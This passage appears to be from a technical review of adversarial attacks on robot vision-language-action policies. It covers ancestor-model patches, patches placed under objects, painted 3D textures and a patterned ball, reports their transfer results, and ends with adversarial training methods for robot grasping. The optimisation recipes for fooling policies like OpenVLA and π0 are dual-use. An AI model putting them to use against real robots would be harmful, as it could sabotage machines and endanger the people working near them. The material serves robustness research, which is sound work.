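In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed patches using only the victim model's ancestor, the public vision-language model that the victim's developers trained further on robot data. The ancestor of OpenVLA and UniVLA is Prismatic-7B, and that of π0.5 is PaliGemma-3B.

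Prismatic divides an image into 256 squares and passes one vector per square to its language model. With $v_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ the vectors for square $i$ without and with the patch, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{vis}} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,\tilde v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(v_i,\tilde v_j)/\tau)} + 2\cos(v_i,\tilde v_i)\right].$$

The first term makes it hard to tell which patched vector belongs to which square, and the second turns each vector away from its clean version. The sum includes every square, so the patch has to disturb parts of the image that it doesn't cover.

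Another loss acts on the image vectors at an intermediate layer of the language model. Software lists words for the target object, its attributes and its location, and the loss weakens the match between the image vectors and the directions the model uses to output those words. The combined attack starts with $L_{\text{vis}}$ alone and adds the word loss only after $L_{\text{vis}}$ has disrupted the vectors enough. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, OpenVLA's success rate was 39% under this staged attack, compared with 47% when both losses ran from the start.

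Over all four suites, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 69% to 49% with a random patch and 33% with the combined attack. UniVLA's fell from 93% to 68% with a random patch and 46% with the attack. A random patch alone caused more than half of each model's total drop, perhaps because the patch appeared at a random position in each run and could cover the target. π0.5 was almost unaffected, succeeding in 97% of runs without a patch, 95% with a random one and 94% under attack. Pang and colleagues ran no tests on physical robots.

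### Placing the patch under an object

Liu and colleagues' 25 cm patch lies under the object that the robot has to move. They computed it on FastWAM, with the two-camera model of perspective and occlusion described earlier. FastWAM plans 32 actions at a time and holds one internal vector for each, just before it converts them into movements. If $H$ and $\tilde H$ contain all 32 vectors without and with the patch, the attacker maximises either

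$$\frac{\|\tilde H - H\|}{\|H\|} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-\cos(\tilde H, H).$$

Neither loss specifies a wrong movement, so one patch can work against tasks that need different movements. The attackers optimised the patch on the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite.

They also recomputed earlier attacks on FastWAM, with the same patch size and placement. One, from *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), targets only the image encoder. Another, Tae and Lee's DRIFT, attacks the first denoising step. The table gives success rates over 400 simulated runs per condition, using the first of Liu and colleagues' two losses.

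| Policy | No patch | Random | TAPDreamer | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (substitute) | 96% | 62% | 42% | 49% | 41% | 35% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 89% | 81% | 56% | 42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 82% | 75% | 45% | 41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 85% | 66% | 55% | 49% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 75% | 49% | 35% | 24% |

The losses closest to the action output transferred best. This is surprising because UADA also targets actions but transfers badly. The difference may be that UADA depends on OpenVLA's particular action bins, while these losses only maximize the change in FastWAM's internal plan.

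Six of the tasks involve two movable objects. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second, the five policies completed only 10 of 300 runs. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot still handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore probably choose which object the robot fails to handle by moving the patch. A random patch under the second object would be a useful control, since robots may also fail more often late in a long task.

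Liu and colleagues report that printed copies disrupted a real robot too, but the main paper gives no success rates.

### Four kinds of transfer

Papers use "transfer" to mean a change of model, task, scene or robot, and the table separates these. Each entry gives the percentage success rate without a patch, with a random patch and under attack. A dash means there is no separate result.

| Attack | New model | New task | New scene | New robot |
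|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | OpenVLA-OFT: 98 / – / 6; π0: 92 / – / 86 | OpenVLA-OFT: 99 / – / 6 | OpenVLA-OFT: 98 / – / 40 | Changed with the scene |
| Pang and colleagues | OpenVLA: 69 / 49 / 33; π0.5: 97 / 95 / 94 | – | OpenVLA: 69 / 49 / 33 | Changed with the scene |
| Fu and colleagues | UniVLA: 95 / 93 / 26 | – | UniVLA: 95 / 93 / 27 | Changed with the scene |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT: 96 / 88 / 49; π0: 93 / 76 / 24 | FastWAM: 96 / 69 / 44 | – | – |
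| Lu and colleagues | DreamWAM: 98 / 86 / 1; Motus: 87 / 82 / 11 | FastWAM: 98 / 81 / 0 | – | – |

Only the two FastWAM entries change the task while keeping the model fixed. Liu and colleagues' average of 44% combines very different results across suites. On the Object suite, FastWAM succeeded 10% of the time with the optimised patch, compared with 69% with a random patch. On the Spatial suite, it succeeded 58% of the time with the optimised patch and 55% with a random one, so optimising the patch made the attack no more effective there.

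The "new scene" results come from patches computed on recordings of a real WidowX arm and tested in LIBERO, which simulates a Franka arm, so both the scene and the robot changed. Pang's and Fu's attacks remained almost as effective. UPA-RFAS lost much of its effect, but its patches were also computed on a different version of OpenVLA from the one they were tested on.

Results for older attacks conflict. The original UADA paper reported that patches computed on real recordings made OpenVLA fail in every simulated run. When Fu and colleagues repeated this, OpenVLA failed in 36% of runs, barely more than the 32% with random noise. This difference is unexplained, so claims that a new attack transfers several times better than UADA depend on whose version of UADA is the baseline.

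### What the victims have in common

If a shared image encoder explains transfer, patches should stop working on models with a different encoder. Pang and colleagues tested this by attacking OpenVLA with patches from three public models. OpenVLA succeeded 33% of the time against patches from its ancestor, and 44% against patches from LLaVA-1.5, which has the same language model but a different encoder. Against patches from PaliGemma, which has a different language model and a different encoder, it succeeded 49% of the time, the same as with a random patch.

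Transfer falls as models share fewer parts. But OpenVLA and its ancestor also share the layer that connects the encoder to the language model, so the encoder may not explain all of the transfer between them. PaliGemma's encoder is also based on SigLIP, as is half of OpenVLA's, so a similar design doesn't seem to be enough for transfer without similar weights.

TAPDreamer provides stronger evidence of transfer. Lu and colleagues used six images from one task to optimise a patch that maximises the change in the output of a public encoder shared by FastWAM, DreamWAM and Motus. With the patch, all three models failed in at least 89% of simulated runs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a patch optimised with the same loss did no better than a random patch on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which use other encoders.

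Lu and colleagues also tested the attack on a real SO-101 arm, with 50 trials per condition. The patch made for FastWAM cut FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. Their attacker can replace pixels in the camera image, though, so a printed patch might be less effective. Even in simulation, FastWAM still succeeded 42% of the time when the patch had to lie under an object instead of filling a corner of the image.

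Shared encoders can't explain Liu and colleagues' own results, because their patch harmed π0 more than FastWAM. But the policies had all learned LIBERO's tasks, and the patch came from LIBERO demonstrations. Perhaps policies that learn from the same demonstrations rely on the same cues near the target. Computing the patch on images from outside LIBERO would test this.

The robot's arm may be another shared weakness. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense* suggests that encoders overfit to arms because one appears in nearly every training image. Pang and colleagues found that OpenVLA's UADA patches, which often resemble an arm, cut π0.5's success rate to as little as 83%, while patches from π0.5's ancestor left it above 92%. But imitating an arm is not enough. When Fu and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of an arm, UniVLA's failure rate rose only from 5% to 10%, and their attack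 lost most of its effect without the term that disrupts the real arm's features.

Pang and colleagues attribute π0.5's resistance to large changes in its features during robot training and to denoising steps that smooth out errors. Tae and Lee's results count against the second explanation. Their patch, made with access to π0.5's weights, covered only about 2% of the wrist camera's image but made the model fail on nearly every task it could otherwise do. The change in features is therefore the more likely explanation.

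The "model-agnostic" attack, EDPA, uses a loss that works on many models, but the attacker needs each victim's encoder and computes a new patch for it, so the results don't measure transfer between models. These patches reduced average success from 75% to 0% for OpenVLA, from 97% to 35% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 85% to 54% for π0. With random patches, success was 53%, 86% and 81%, respectively. When Pang and colleagues instead computed EDPA patches on OpenVLA's ancestor, success was 46%, close to the 49% with a random patch. Robot training may have changed the encoder too much for patches made with this loss to transfer.

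The EDPA paper's defence transferred between attacks. Retraining OpenVLA's encoder on EDPA patches alone raised the success rate from 0% to 34% under EDPA, from 3% to 22% under UADA and from 3% to 39% under UPA. Without a patch, the success rate fell from 75% to 73%.

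## Adversarial textures wrapped around the object

An attacker can repaint the object that the robot has to handle, so the pattern moves and turns with the object, unlike a patch on the table. *Tex3D*, from April 2026, uses this attack against vision-language-action models. It changes only the object's colours, so the object is no harder to hold unless the new coating is slippery.

### Getting a gradient back to the paint

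To optimize a texture by gradient descent, the attacker has to know how a small change in each colour would alter the robot's action. The policy is a neural network, so the attacker can compute gradients back to the pixels of the camera image. But in LIBERO those pixels come from the physics simulator MuJoCo, whose renderer is not differentiable, so the attacker cannot compute gradients back to the texture.

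The missing step is fairly simple when only colours change. On a matte surface, the pixel at $x$ shows

$$I(x) = s(x)\sum_i w_i(x)\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ are the colours at the corners of the visible triangle, $w_i$ measures how close the pixel is to each corner, and $s$ is the brightness of the light there. The derivative with respect to $c_i$ is just $s(x)\,w_i(x)$. (Shape is harder, because moving a surface also changes which triangle each pixel shows.) A differentiable renderer makes these derivatives available to the optimiser.

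*Tex3D* combines two renderers:

1. MuJoCo runs the task and draws the background $B$.
2. A differentiable renderer, nvdiffrast, draws only the target object, using the same pose, camera and lighting.
3. The software combines the two images as $I = M\odot R(c) + (1-M)\odot B$, where $R(c)$ is the object drawn with colours $c$ and the mask $M$ marks its pixels.
4. The policy processes the combined image, and the gradient of the attacker's loss passes back through $R$ to the colours.

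Lee and colleagues had used the same split a month earlier, on an object that the robot was supposed to ignore.

If the second renderer puts the object in slightly the wrong place or light, the optimiser adapts the texture to images the robot never receives. Against OpenVLA, the full attack caused failures in 88% of simulated runs. Leaving out the pose and camera matching cut this to 66%, and leaving out the lighting cut it to 77%. Rendering the whole scene in nvdiffrast gave 85% and took more than three times as long per step. With the object's original colours, switching to composited images changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, so compositing itself does little harm.

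*UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each light's position and colour, and each object's reflectivity, until the rendered object matches the simulator's images. It then freezes these settings and optimises the texture.

### Weighting the frames

One texture has to work throughout a run, but an error while the gripper closes usually matters more than one while the arm is still far away. *Tex3D* therefore gives more weight to frames in which the model's visual features are changing quickly or abruptly. If $\phi_t$ is the vector of features at frame $t$, the usual discrete measures of speed and acceleration are

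$$v_t = \|\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}\|, \qquad a_t = \|\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\|.$$

Suppose a single feature has values 0, 1, 2, 5 and 5 in successive frames. At the second frame, the speed is 1 and the acceleration is 0, because the change is steady. At the third frame they are 1 and 2, and at the fourth they are 3 and 3. If the weight were the sum of speed and acceleration, these three frames would get 10%, 30% and 60% of the total.

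In a published example from one run, the frame weight is 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while the arm reaches, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 while the arm carries the object and 0.20 when it puts the object down. Against OpenVLA, this weighting caused failures in 88% of runs, compared with 82% for equal weights and 74% for random ones. Most of the attack's strength doesn't depend on the weighting, but emphasising the wrong frames clearly weakens it.

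### One colour per vertex

A texture is normally a flat image stretched over the object's surface, and an attacker could set each pixel freely. *Tex3D* instead stores one colour at each vertex of the mesh and blends between them, so colours change gradually across each triangle. A mesh with 5,000 vertices has 15,000 colour values to optimise, while a 1,024-by-1,024 texture has 3.1 million.

Each vertex colour affects all the triangles around it, so its gradient combines information from many pixels and views. Fine speckle that works in only one view can't form, and a smooth pattern has less detail for a printer or a blurred camera to lose. But the pattern can't be finer than the mesh. A box with eight vertices could hold only eight vertex colours, so the attacker would have to subdivide its faces to add detail.

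With frame weighting in both cases, switching from free pixels to vertex colours raised the failure rate from 83% to 88% for OpenVLA and from 58% to 69% for π0.5. These figures are for the models the attacker optimised against. Smooth patterns plausibly also transfer better to other models, because they are less able to exploit the details of one network, but this comparison doesn't test that.

Lee and colleagues optimise the texture for distant views first and gradually move closer, because a wrist camera captures only broad shapes from far away and fine detail from close up. This order drew the gripper to the patterned object in 80% of simulated runs. Mixing all distances from the start gave 74%. Starting close gave 67%, because the later distant views blurred the detail the optimiser had already found.

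### Disrupting the task or choosing the movement

The untargeted attack only pushes the model away from its normal behaviour. The targeted one specifies an action for every frame:

$$c^\star = \arg\min_c \sum_t w_t\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\pi(O_{t,k}(c),\, l) - a_t^{\text{target}}\big\|_2.$$

Here $O_{t,k}(c)$ is frame $t$ seen from the $k$-th of $K$ views, $l$ is the instruction and $w_t$ is the frame's weight. The target actions $a_t^{\text{target}}$ lead the gripper towards a different object or place. The attacker also varies poses, distances, brightness and blur during optimisation, as with a printed patch.

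The table gives percentage failure rates for the targeted attack, with 50 runs per task. The first two columns are averages over the four suites.

| Model | No attack | Random noise on object | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1 | 31.1 | 96.7 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 92.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 6.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| π0 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
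| π0.5 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 71.3 | 72.1 |

The untargeted attack is only slightly weaker, with average failure rates from 69% for π0.5 to 88% for OpenVLA. Painting the object plain green, red, yellow or blue raised the failure rates of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT by less than 9 percentage points on every suite. Image compression, added noise, blurring and coarser colours barely helped OpenVLA, which still failed in about 87% of runs.

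A robot can fail a task without making the movement the attacker wanted. *Tex3D* also measures the distance between the attacked actions and the target actions, which averages 0.018 for OpenVLA and 0.037 for π0.5. If these are averages per action value, OpenVLA's actions miss the targets by only two or three bins. But the targets are plausible movements, so the robot's normal actions may already be fairly close to some of them. Judging how much closer the attack brings the actions to the targets requires the same measurement without the attack.

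### One texture for ten tasks

*Tex3D* computes a separate texture for each task. Because an object may take part in many tasks, Dai and colleagues optimise one texture for all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite. They apply it to either the bowl or the plate, and in their main tests they try to induce an upward command. The table shows percentage success rates on the Spatial and Goal suites, with 100 simulated runs each.

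| Texture | OpenVLA, plate | OpenVLA, bowl | π0.5, plate | π0.5, bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 / 77 | 77 / 78 | 100 / 96 | 99 / 95 |
| Random noise | 80 / 67 | 53 / 62 | 97 / 97 | 98 / 95 |
| Optimised | 53 / 58 | 25 / 29 | 33 / 77 | 40 / 72 |

For π0.5, nearly all of the damage comes from the optimisation. For OpenVLA with the bowl on Spatial tasks, random noise accounts for 24 points of the loss and optimisation for another 28, so almost half of the loss comes from the bowl looking unfamiliar. Noise did much less harm in the *Tex3D* tests, where it raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 9 points. This may be because *Tex3D* only perturbed the original colours, whereas Dai and colleagues replaced the whole texture with noise. Replacement is the stricter control for any attack that can choose colours freely.

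They also compared each action under attack with the action the model would have taken in the same state without the texture. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Spatial textures shifted π0.5's vertical command upwards by 0.11 for the plate and 0.18 for the bowl. OpenVLA's average shift never exceeded 0.03 in the intended direction. For the bowl on Spatial tasks, the average shift was slightly downward, yet the model failed in 75% of runs, so the texture disrupted OpenVLA without steering it as intended.

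Dai and colleagues also tried five other directions against π0.5 with the plate. The model succeeded in 33% of Spatial runs with an upward target, 38% to 68% with horizontal ones and 91% with a downward one. The gripper has to move down to reach the object anyway, so a downward push often matches the motion the task requires.

The two attacks also give conflicting results on transfer. *Tex3D* textures computed on OpenVLA made π0.5 fail in 28% to 37% of runs, while those of Dai and colleagues made it fail in only 3% to 8%, close to its normal rate. Both teams optimised these textures against OpenVLA's actions, so the gap can't be due to a different kind of loss. A texture that has to work on ten tasks may be less effective than one made for a single task. Pang and colleagues' flat patches hardly transferred to π0.5 either, which makes the lower failure rates more believable.

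In the other direction, textures made for π0.5 left OpenVLA with success rates of 26% to 61%. Part of that effect comes from OpenVLA's general sensitivity to appearance. On the Spatial bowl tasks, its success rate fell to 25% with textures computed for OpenVLA on that suite, 24% with textures computed for OpenVLA on the other suite, and 26% with textures computed for π0.5.

### Painted objects beside the task

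The pattern can also go on an object that the robot should leave alone, such as the mustard bottle that Lee and colleagues painted. When they optimised the texture without the loss that pulls the gripper towards the bottle, it attracted the gripper in less than 0.1% of runs, so the pull comes from the targeted optimisation. The method worked less well on more complicated shapes. The robot reached for the painted object in 60% of runs with a toy dog and 63% with a toy duck, compared with 79% for the bottle in the same set of tests.

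The pattern also transferred to policies with other image encoders. It attracted the policy it was made for 79% of the time, and three others 57% to 71% of the time. On the real arm, the attack still worked under steady changes in brightness, and the policy missed its target in 60% to 73% of trials. Under changing light from a monitor, it missed in 50%.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm and placed it at random in the workspace. They attacked π0 and RDT, a diffusion-based model for two-armed robots, without using either model's gradients. At each step, they choose a random direction $\Delta$ that raises or lowers every colour value in the texture $P$, run the robot with the texture nudged both ways, and estimate

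$$\nabla_P L \approx \frac{L(P+h\Delta)-L(P-h\Delta)}{2h}\,\Delta^{-1},$$

where $h$ is the size of the nudge and $\Delta^{-1}$ inverts each entry. This takes two evaluations however many colours there are (here 49,152 values), but the estimate is very noisy. The optimisation took about a week on one graphics card.

The loss is meant to reward task failure, departures from the normal path and abrupt changes of direction. The first two terms are printed with the wrong sign for a loss that the algorithm minimises, so minus signs are probably missing.

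Averaged over 13 simulated tasks on a clean table, the ball cut RDT's success rate from 60% to 27% and π0's from 77% to 37%. In scenes with clutter and varied lighting, both fell from about a third to 2%. Yang and colleagues don't test a plain or randomly patterned ball, so some of the drop could come from the ball distracting the robot or getting in its way. But in their ablations, a ball optimised only for abrupt changes of direction reduced success by just 8 to 12 percentage points, so a ball's mere presence probably accounts for only a small part of the full effect.

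They also printed the ball and tested it on a real two-armed robot. Across five tasks, RDT's success rate fell from 43% to 18% and π0's from 60% to 28%. In all ten combinations of model and task, the real-world drop was 79% to 84% of the drop in simulation. This range is surprisingly narrow, because even with 100 trials per condition, sampling error would typically shift each ratio by 13 to 25 percentage points, so an independent replication would be valuable.

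### Textures compared with flat patches

Lee and colleagues provide the best matched comparison, because they optimised a flat patch, the top of a thin slab, in the same way as their solid object. As the view became more oblique, the share of runs in which the patch attracted the gripper fell from 73% to 11%. The solid object's share also fell by more than half, from 78% to 34%, but it fell less than the patch's, so most of the solid object's advantage comes from oblique views. Over all angles, the solid object attracted the gripper more often than the patch by 18 percentage points, but made the policy miss its target more often by only 9.

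*Tex3D* compares its textures with the patches of Wang and colleagues, the team behind UADA. In simulation, the flat patch was stronger than the texture from the original view, where it made every run fail. Changing the camera angle cut the failure rate with the patch to 67%, and rotating the object cut it to 63%, while the rate with the texture stayed between 81% and 88%. But the patch is a weak baseline for robustness to these changes, since its designers pasted it into images without modelling perspective.

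For the hardware test, the team 3D-printed both the ordinary and the altered objects, so a difference in material could not have caused the failures. A Franka Panda arm with a single colour camera attempted each task 100 times. Across several positions, the arm failed in about 67% of trials with the texture, 41% to 51% with the flat patch, and 50% to 57% with a patch optimised over varied views and lighting. The texture's failure rate is about 20 points below the simulated average for OpenVLA. Subtracting the failure rate with randomly coloured prints would show how much of the 67% is due to the pattern.

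Varying the views during optimisation already reduces the patch's disadvantage. A patch that also accounts for perspective and occlusion, as Liu and colleagues' does, would be a fairer comparison. Moving their patch from under the target object to the most effective of three other spots on the table raised the five policies' success rates from 24–49% to 50–80%. A flat patch can therefore lower success rates considerably, but someone has to put it in the right place, while a texture is always on the object.

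A flat patch can be larger than the object, so it can fill more of the image. With the camera from the earlier example, an object 10 cm wide covers about 2% of the image from 60 cm away, while a 25 cm sheet facing the camera would cover six times as much. The camera also can't see the far side of a solid object, so the attacker has to pattern the whole surface to use whichever part is visible.

The gripper also hides some of the pattern around the time of the grasp, when the frame weights are highest. Much of the attack's effect may occur just before the fingers close. Counting failures before and after contact separately would test this.

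Some objects are easier to cover with a printed texture than others. The demonstrations on the *Tex3D* project page include milk and cream cheese, whose flat-sided packages would take a printed label. A sheet of paper also wraps around a can, but it can't cover a bowl or a ball without cuts or wrinkles, because the angles of the triangles that meet at a point on such a surface don't add up to 360 degrees. Those shapes need colour 3D printing or paint. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2024), which attacked image recognition, describes an extra step before printing, in which software unwraps the mesh and converts its colours to flat texture maps.

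A texture also limits the attacker to one object shape. Liu and colleagues criticize this limitation, since their single sheet can go under any object. Repainting requires access to the object itself, perhaps through its packaging, rather than to the table where the sheet is placed.

Adversarial textures may be harder to defend against than patches. A defence such as RECLAIM can cover a patch on the table and leave the task visible, but covering the pattern on a painted bowl hides the bowl the robot has to find. The defender would have to restore the object's normal appearance or train the policy to ignore its colours, and a policy told to pick up "the black bowl" can't ignore colour completely.

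## Training against opponents and generated objects

Retraining an image encoder on patched images makes a vision-language-action model less sensitive to patches. Grasping researchers had started training robots against opponents years earlier, for a different reason. Their opponents shake, pull, move or reshape the object, so they mostly expose weak grasps rather than errors in how a network processes images.

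The Ferrari-Canny metric scores a grasp by how well it resists a push in its weakest direction, as if an opponent had chosen that direction. In the methods below, a network, a person or an optimiser acts as the opponent during training or planning.

### A network that shakes and snatches

A robot that teaches itself to grasp has to judge its own attempts. A force sensor in the gripper can confirm that the fingers closed on something, but it scores a precarious grasp the same as a firm one. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) trained a second network to make precarious grasps fail.

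The grasping network takes a small patch of the camera image and outputs the probability of success for each of 18 gripper angles, spaced 10 degrees apart. The opponent has nearly the same design. It takes the image patch around the grasp, rotated to line up with the fingers, and predicts how likely each of its actions is to dislodge the object. It has 15 ways to shake the arm (five hand orientations and three directions). In a later version, it controls the robot's other arm, which can grab the object and pull, using any of 36 combinations of position and angle.

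Training with the shaking opponent goes as follows:

1. The grasping network learns from 40,000 earlier attempts, using the sensor's verdicts.
2. The robot grasps objects and shakes them at random, and the opponent learns which shakes work.
3. The robot collects a new batch of grasps. After each success, it performs the shake that the opponent rates most likely to dislodge the object.
4. The opponent retrains on the new data, then the grasping network does, and the robot returns to step 3.

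The opponent influences the grasping network through the training label:

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the grasp failed,}\\ 1 - \alpha\,\max_u \Phi(u) & \text{if it succeeded.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the predicted probability that action $u$ dislodges the object, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the opponent. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a grasp that the best shake would break 80% of the time gets a label of 0.6 instead of 1.

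Pinto and colleagues reduced the grip from 35 to 7 newtons during this training to favour the opponent. The robot attempted about 9,000 grasps over three rounds of shaking. About 2,400 succeeded, and the opponent shook 500 of those loose. Two rounds of snatching added 2,000 attempts, with 700 successful grasps and 200 snatches. The baseline trained on 56,000 ordinary grasps, slightly more data than the other network's 51,000, because the team reasoned that two arms working in parallel could collect more.

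The table gives success rates over ten attempts on each of ten unfamiliar objects.

| Training after the first 40,000 grasps | Extra grasps | 7 N grip | Full grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 16,000 | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking, first round | about 3,000 | 43% | – |
| Shaking, two rounds | 6,000 | 52% | – |
| Shaking, three rounds | 9,000 | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 11,000 | 65% | 82% |

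The test only required the robot to lift the object 30 cm, so practice against an opponent improved ordinary lifting. The shakes in the first round appear to have been random. If so, a weak grip and random shaking weren't enough to beat the baseline, and the gains came once the opponent had learned how to shake. By then, though, the robot also had more data.

With the full grip, five objects improved, four stayed the same, and a hand tool got worse, falling from ten successes to six. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 82% against 68% only about one time in fifty, but ten objects are too few to show how much the method helps with objects in general. No network could lift one of the objects, a ring toy, at 7 N, but every network lifted it in all ten attempts at full grip with rubber on the fingers. The failures at 7 N were probably due to too little friction and force, which training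 can't change.

### A person at the keyboard

In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a person watched a simulated robot grasp an object and then tried to pull it free by pressing a key for one of six directions. The strength of the pull was fixed for each object and was meant to break an unstable grasp but not a firm one. The robot received only the outcome, as a label of 1 if the object stayed in the gripper, $1-\alpha$ if the person pulled it out, and 0 if the grasp had failed to begin with.

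Twenty-five people, five for each of five objects, each trained the robot for about ten minutes. The table gives averages over the objects, calculated from the published results.

| Opponent in training | Grasped the object | Kept it after a random pull |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 26% |
| Simulated | 59% | 47% |
| Person | 67% | 47% |

Duan and colleagues expected people to be better opponents than a network, because people can judge from an object's shape where to pull, but they found no significant difference. Almost any pull dislodged a badly grasped bottle, so judgement hardly helped. Some grasps on a stick failed only when it was pulled along its length, and robots trained by people did much better with the stick (93% success without a pull, compared with 64% for robots trained by the simulated opponent). At least one participant stopped using the pulls that were difficult for the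 robot, apparently to help it.

The comparison is noisy because five people training the robot on the same round nut produced success rates from 52% to 84%, and the results include only one robot per object for each of the other two conditions. In a further test, one of the paper's authors trained the robot for 200 grasps on all five objects, placed in random positions. The robot then succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 28% after the same amount of training against the simulated opponent. An expert may therefore be a better opponent than a typical participant, though each figure comes from a single run.

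*Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) uses a human opponent during demonstrations. One person steers the robot while another changes the scene, the objects or the instruction partway through the task. The resulting demonstrations include corrections, which ordinary ones mostly lack.

### Objects that try to escape

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *GraspARL*, put the object on a plate that the opponent moves. The opponent can slide the plate in two directions and turn it while the robot tries to grasp the object. The robot and the opponent learn together by trial and error in simulation.

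Wu and colleagues found a zero-sum game, in which each side gains exactly what the other loses, unsuitable for training a robot against a moving plate, because moving the plate away is much easier than grasping something off it. They gave the robot extra rewards for bringing the gripper close to the object and around it, and penalties for bumping into it. The plate's reward depends only on its distance from the gripper. The robot also tended to adapt to the plate's latest behaviour, so they saved earlier plate controllers and finished the robot's training against a random selection of them.

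In simulation, the robot outperformed three other methods at every plate speed, on arcs, ovals and random paths that none of the methods had trained on. Removing the opponent reduced success more than removing any other component. But the versions without an opponent trained only on lines, sine waves and circles, so the opponent also made the training paths more varied. Training another robot on random paths without an opponent would show whether variety alone is enough.

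The six test objects were the same ones used in training. A real robot arm succeeded in seven of ten attempts when a small car carried the object at about 5 cm per second. Wu and colleagues report no results for other methods on that hardware.

An opponent can also help a robot plan a single grasp, without any training. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis*, do this for hands with several fingers when the object's shape is known. One optimiser positions the hand. The other controls the object and looks for the largest small movement that doesn't run into the hand. If $\phi(x, T)$ is negative when hand pose $x$ overlaps the object after movement $T$, the grasp is firm when

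$$\phi(x, I) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(x, T) < 0 \ \text{ for every small movement } T \neq I,$$

where $I$ means no movement. The hand doesn't overlap the object where it is, but any small movement would push the object into the hand. The optimisers take turns for up to ten rounds. The first blocks the escape that the second has just found, and the second looks for another.

The condition ignores friction, so it rejects many grasps that would hold. Without friction, for example, a can could slide out along its axis unless something blocked its ends. When no hand pose blocks every movement, the game can cycle, with the object escaping left, then right, then left again.

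Chen and colleagues simulated three hands grasping 58 objects, pushed each grasped object in six directions, and counted a grasp as successful if the object moved less than 2 cm. The planner succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 68% for D(R,O), a network that had trained on 48 of the same objects. The planner's advantage was largest with a five-fingered hand (75% against 55%), but D(R,O) did slightly better with a three-fingered hand. Removing the opponent lowered the planner's success rate by 25.6 percentage points according to the paper's results, or 27.4 according to its abstract. Two real hands succeeded in 85% and 87.5% of 40 trials each, but the team tested no other planner on them for comparison.

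Planning takes about a second or less, so the robot can plan again if the object changes. In one simulation, the hand kept hold of an object that gradually turned from a bottle into a cylinder, a computer mouse, a cube and an apple. An altered shape should therefore be less of a problem for this planner than for a stored grasp, provided the robot measures the new shape accurately.

### Generating harder objects

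The opponents so far leave the object's shape alone. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, introduce DRAGEN, which generates new objects that the current policy finds harder and adds them to its training set. For grasping, it works like this:

1. One network compresses each training object into 128 numbers, and another rebuilds a shape from them. Similar shapes get similar numbers, so a small change might turn a mug into one with a narrower opening.
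2. The simulator tests the policy on each object, raising the friction coefficient from 0.10 to 0.55 until the grasp holds. The more friction the grasp needs, the higher the object's cost. A third network learns to predict this cost from the 128 numbers.
3. The software picks 128 objects and changes their numbers by gradient ascent on the predicted cost.
4. It rebuilds the shapes, adds them to the training set, retrains the policy and starts again, for 30 rounds.

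Ren and Majumdar graded the cost function by friction after a version that recorded only success or failure produced shapes with little useful variety.

An unlimited search would soon produce unrealistic objects, so the theory restricts it to a Wasserstein ball. The training objects can be pictured as equal piles of sand in the space of 128-number descriptions. Turning them into a different collection means moving the sand, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels under the most efficient plan. A ball of radius $\rho$ contains every collection within distance $\rho$ of the training objects, so the opponent may change all the objects slightly or a few of them a lot.

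The policy should do as well as possible on the worst collection in the ball. Searching the whole ball is impractical, so DRAGEN replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on distance. Starting from an object's original description $z_0$, each step is

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\big[\tilde C(z) - \lambda\,\|z - z_0\|\big],$$

where $\tilde C$ is the predicted cost, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The software stops once the predicted cost has risen by a set amount. It also limits how steeply $\tilde C$ can change, so that objects with similar descriptions have similar predicted costs. Without that limit, distance in this space would say little about difficulty.

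Ren and Majumdar compared DRAGEN with two other methods, domain randomisation (here, joining simple shapes at random to make new objects) and adding EGAD's evolved shapes. All the policies started from the same 255 synthetic objects. The simulated results cover 205 other objects and are averaged over ten training runs, apparently at a friction coefficient of 0.4. In the real tests, three policies per method attempted 40 everyday objects.

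| Objects added in training | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 84% |
| Domain randomisation | 81% | 90% |
| EGAD | 83% | 91% |
| DRAGEN | 88% | 97% |

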